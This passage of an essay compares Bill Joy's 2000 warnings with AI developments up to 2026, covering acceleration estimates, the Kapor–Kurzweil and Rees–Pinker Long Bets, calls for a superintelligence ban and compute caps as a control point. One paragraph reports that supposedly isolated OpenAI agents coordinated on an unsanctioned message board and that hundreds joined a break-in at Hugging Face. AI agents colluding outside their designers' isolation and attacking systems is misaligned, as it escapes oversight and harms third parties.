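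Progress is also getting faster. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data from the AI company Anthropic for "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Brand had worried about this self-acceleration in 2000.

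In "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the AI Futures Project (November 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its forecast is an extrapolation, as Joy's was, and rests mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company. Unlike Joy's, it starts from machines that already do much of the work in question. Joy's date of 2030 seemed far too early to Holland, Dertouzos, and Brown and Duguid in 2000, but on this forecast it might turn out slightly late.

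Joy and his critics both expected the wrong kind of machine. Joy feared a robot species that would reproduce, and Moravec imagined robot industries bidding for land. The powerful machines of 2026 are programs in data centres rather than robots, though programs are easier to copy. Robots that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen are much less advanced.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, who has worked in AI for decades, still said that people who predict catastrophe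 are mistaken. He can fairly point out that a break-in is very far from extinction. But the agents, whose designers had meant to keep them apart, organised themselves in a way that Brown and Duguid thought machines could not.

### Two long bets

Kelly and Brand created something like the forecasting reports that Kelly had proposed in 2000. Wired reported in May 2002 that their Long Bets Foundation would publish wagers on large claims and track them for years or decades, so that forecasters could not quietly forget their mistakes.

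The first wager concerned Joy's third technology. In *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicts that no machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that none will convince human judges in written conversation that it is a person. Kurzweil takes the other side. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

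Kapor argued that people learn mostly from having bodies and feelings, and that much of what they learn never gets written down. Even a machine that had read a whole library, he concluded, would therefore be recognizable as a machine. Kurzweil answered, as he had answered Lanier, that engineers would copy the brain. He estimated the brain's capacity at 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 operations a second per connection, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and expected ordinary silicon to reach this before 2020. He also expected scanners the size of blood cells to map the brain's wiring within 20 to 25 years.

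No such scanners exist, and the language models that now converse fluently do not copy the brain's wiring. They learned largely from huge amounts of text, the method Kapor thought would fail. Kurzweil may therefore win despite being wrong about how it would happen.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the bet's strict rules. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine has to fool at least two judges and also seem as human as at least two of the people. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much easier test with five-minute conversations, and judges picked the model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Two hours with a suspicious expert is harder, partly because the machine has to invent a life and keep the details consistent.

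The bet runs until the end of 2029 and appears to be still open. In October 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave Kurzweil's side an 85 percent chance. Three months earlier, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 percent. Manifold pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so its traders also had to consider whether anyone would organise the contest properly.

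Kelly offered to host a related bet when Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) challenged Elon Musk over whether AI would match people's general abilities by 2029. Other experts raised the stake from $100,000 to $500,000, but Musk did not reply. One of Marcus and Wadhwa's tests was to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI has since gone beyond translating other people's proofs. The main result of OpenAI's work on the Poincaré conjecture is proved in Lean, a proof-checking language.

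In the second wager, made in 2017, the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker argued that only two biological attacks had succeeded, killing five people in total. He also argued that few people wanted senseless destruction, since otherwise bombings would happen every day, and that complicated plots tended to go wrong.

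Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties within the period of the bet. The winner depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory accident or from an animal, which investigators have not established. UnHerd noted in 2021 that the bet had expired without a result. That June, Rees (2021) asked in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* whether it was time to decide a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to end up paying, but thought this would be the wrong result. It is not clear whether Rees and Pinker have settled the bet since.

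This is a serious problem for Kelly's plan to learn from recorded forecasts. The prediction was precise, both sides accepted the terms, and the harm was obvious, but nobody could score the prediction because that required knowing the cause.

### Relinquishment proposed for AI

Joy's remedy has returned in a narrower form. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the statement, as did Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple.

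The statement names one technology, while Joy named three fields, and it sets conditions for lifting the ban. One condition, public support, resembles the vote he suggested at Davos in 2001. But like Joy's essay in 2000, the statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or at what point a machine becomes too capable.

Keep the Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, who directs the same institute, is more definite. It proposes "hard, global limits" that would hold AI's general ability to about the human level, while people went on building tools for particular purposes. Aguirre would limit the computation that developers may use to train or run a model. He calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate", and Joy had answered Moravec in the same way.

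On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking for a halt to the development of the most advanced models. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings, according to "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (Claims Journal, November 2026). A win would stop most of the leading developers without a treaty, but it would not bind Chinese companies, whose best models are only some months behind.

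Such warnings from people in the industry are easy to find. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that one can describe plausible ways AI could kill everyone on Earth, and that it would be "hubris or insanity" to think building it was without risk. He still thought it worth building. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the laboratories and wanted regulation quick enough to keep up. Clark's position is close to More's in 2000, although Clark, unlike More, was selling an AI.

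### The old objections again

Vinod Khosla, who founded Sun with Joy, gave a talk on AI in May 2025. In his slides, *AI* (Khosla 2025), he says that new technologies always come with "fear mongering", which was Myhrvold's answer to Joy. He also lists China alongside existential risk as a worry, much as Merkle had warned that other countries would build whatever Americans gave up. Merkle's argument has grown stronger, because every large country wants more capable AI, whereas hardly anyone had a use for a machine that would consume the biosphere.

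Mills (2026) argues in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future* that the people who invent the future are usually bad at predicting it. Dertouzos had used the history of computing to make a similar argument, and Mills's counts against promises of safety as much as Dertouzos's did.

The computer scientist Terry Winograd objects in *What's up with AI* (2025) that talk of AI as saviour or apocalypse diverts attention from present problems, such as surveillance, unequal incomes and the loss of trust in institutions. Sid Karin made a milder version of this point in 2000. One item on Winograd's list, "Abandoning responsibility", is also an early stage of the drift into dependence on machines, an idea Joy took from Kaczynski. Anyone worried about that dependence therefore has a reason to work on the present problem too.

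### Searching data centres instead of basements

The libertarians' strongest argument was that enforcement would require watching everybody, because dangerous research needed no large facilities. That is currently false for the most advanced AI, which does need them. If a treaty capped training at 10²⁷ operations, a figure Aguirre has proposed, reaching the cap would take about 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI processor of the mid-2020s, running for a year. They would draw roughly 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes, so nobody could run them secretly in a private house. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Inspectors could begin with sales records and electricity meters.

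AI is more like nuclear weapons than Joy expected in that it depends on scarce equipment as well as knowledge. A limit on computing would also pass Vinge's test, because inspectors could enforce it without using a forbidden machine. Biology has no equally convenient point of control. DNA suppliers can screen their orders, but the MIT experiment showed that customers can easily evade the screening.

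The advantage may not last. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued, work that took 80,000 chips would take about 440 after five years and two or three after ten. A government that wanted to keep the same abilities out of reach would have to lower the cap repeatedly, and would eventually have to inspect small companies, then offices, and finally the garages and basements that Postrel wrote about.

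A finished model is also much easier to move than the equipment that made it. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte disk. Anyone who steals or downloads the file still needs powerful servers to run it well, but not the data centre that trained it. An inspection system would therefore have to act before training finished.
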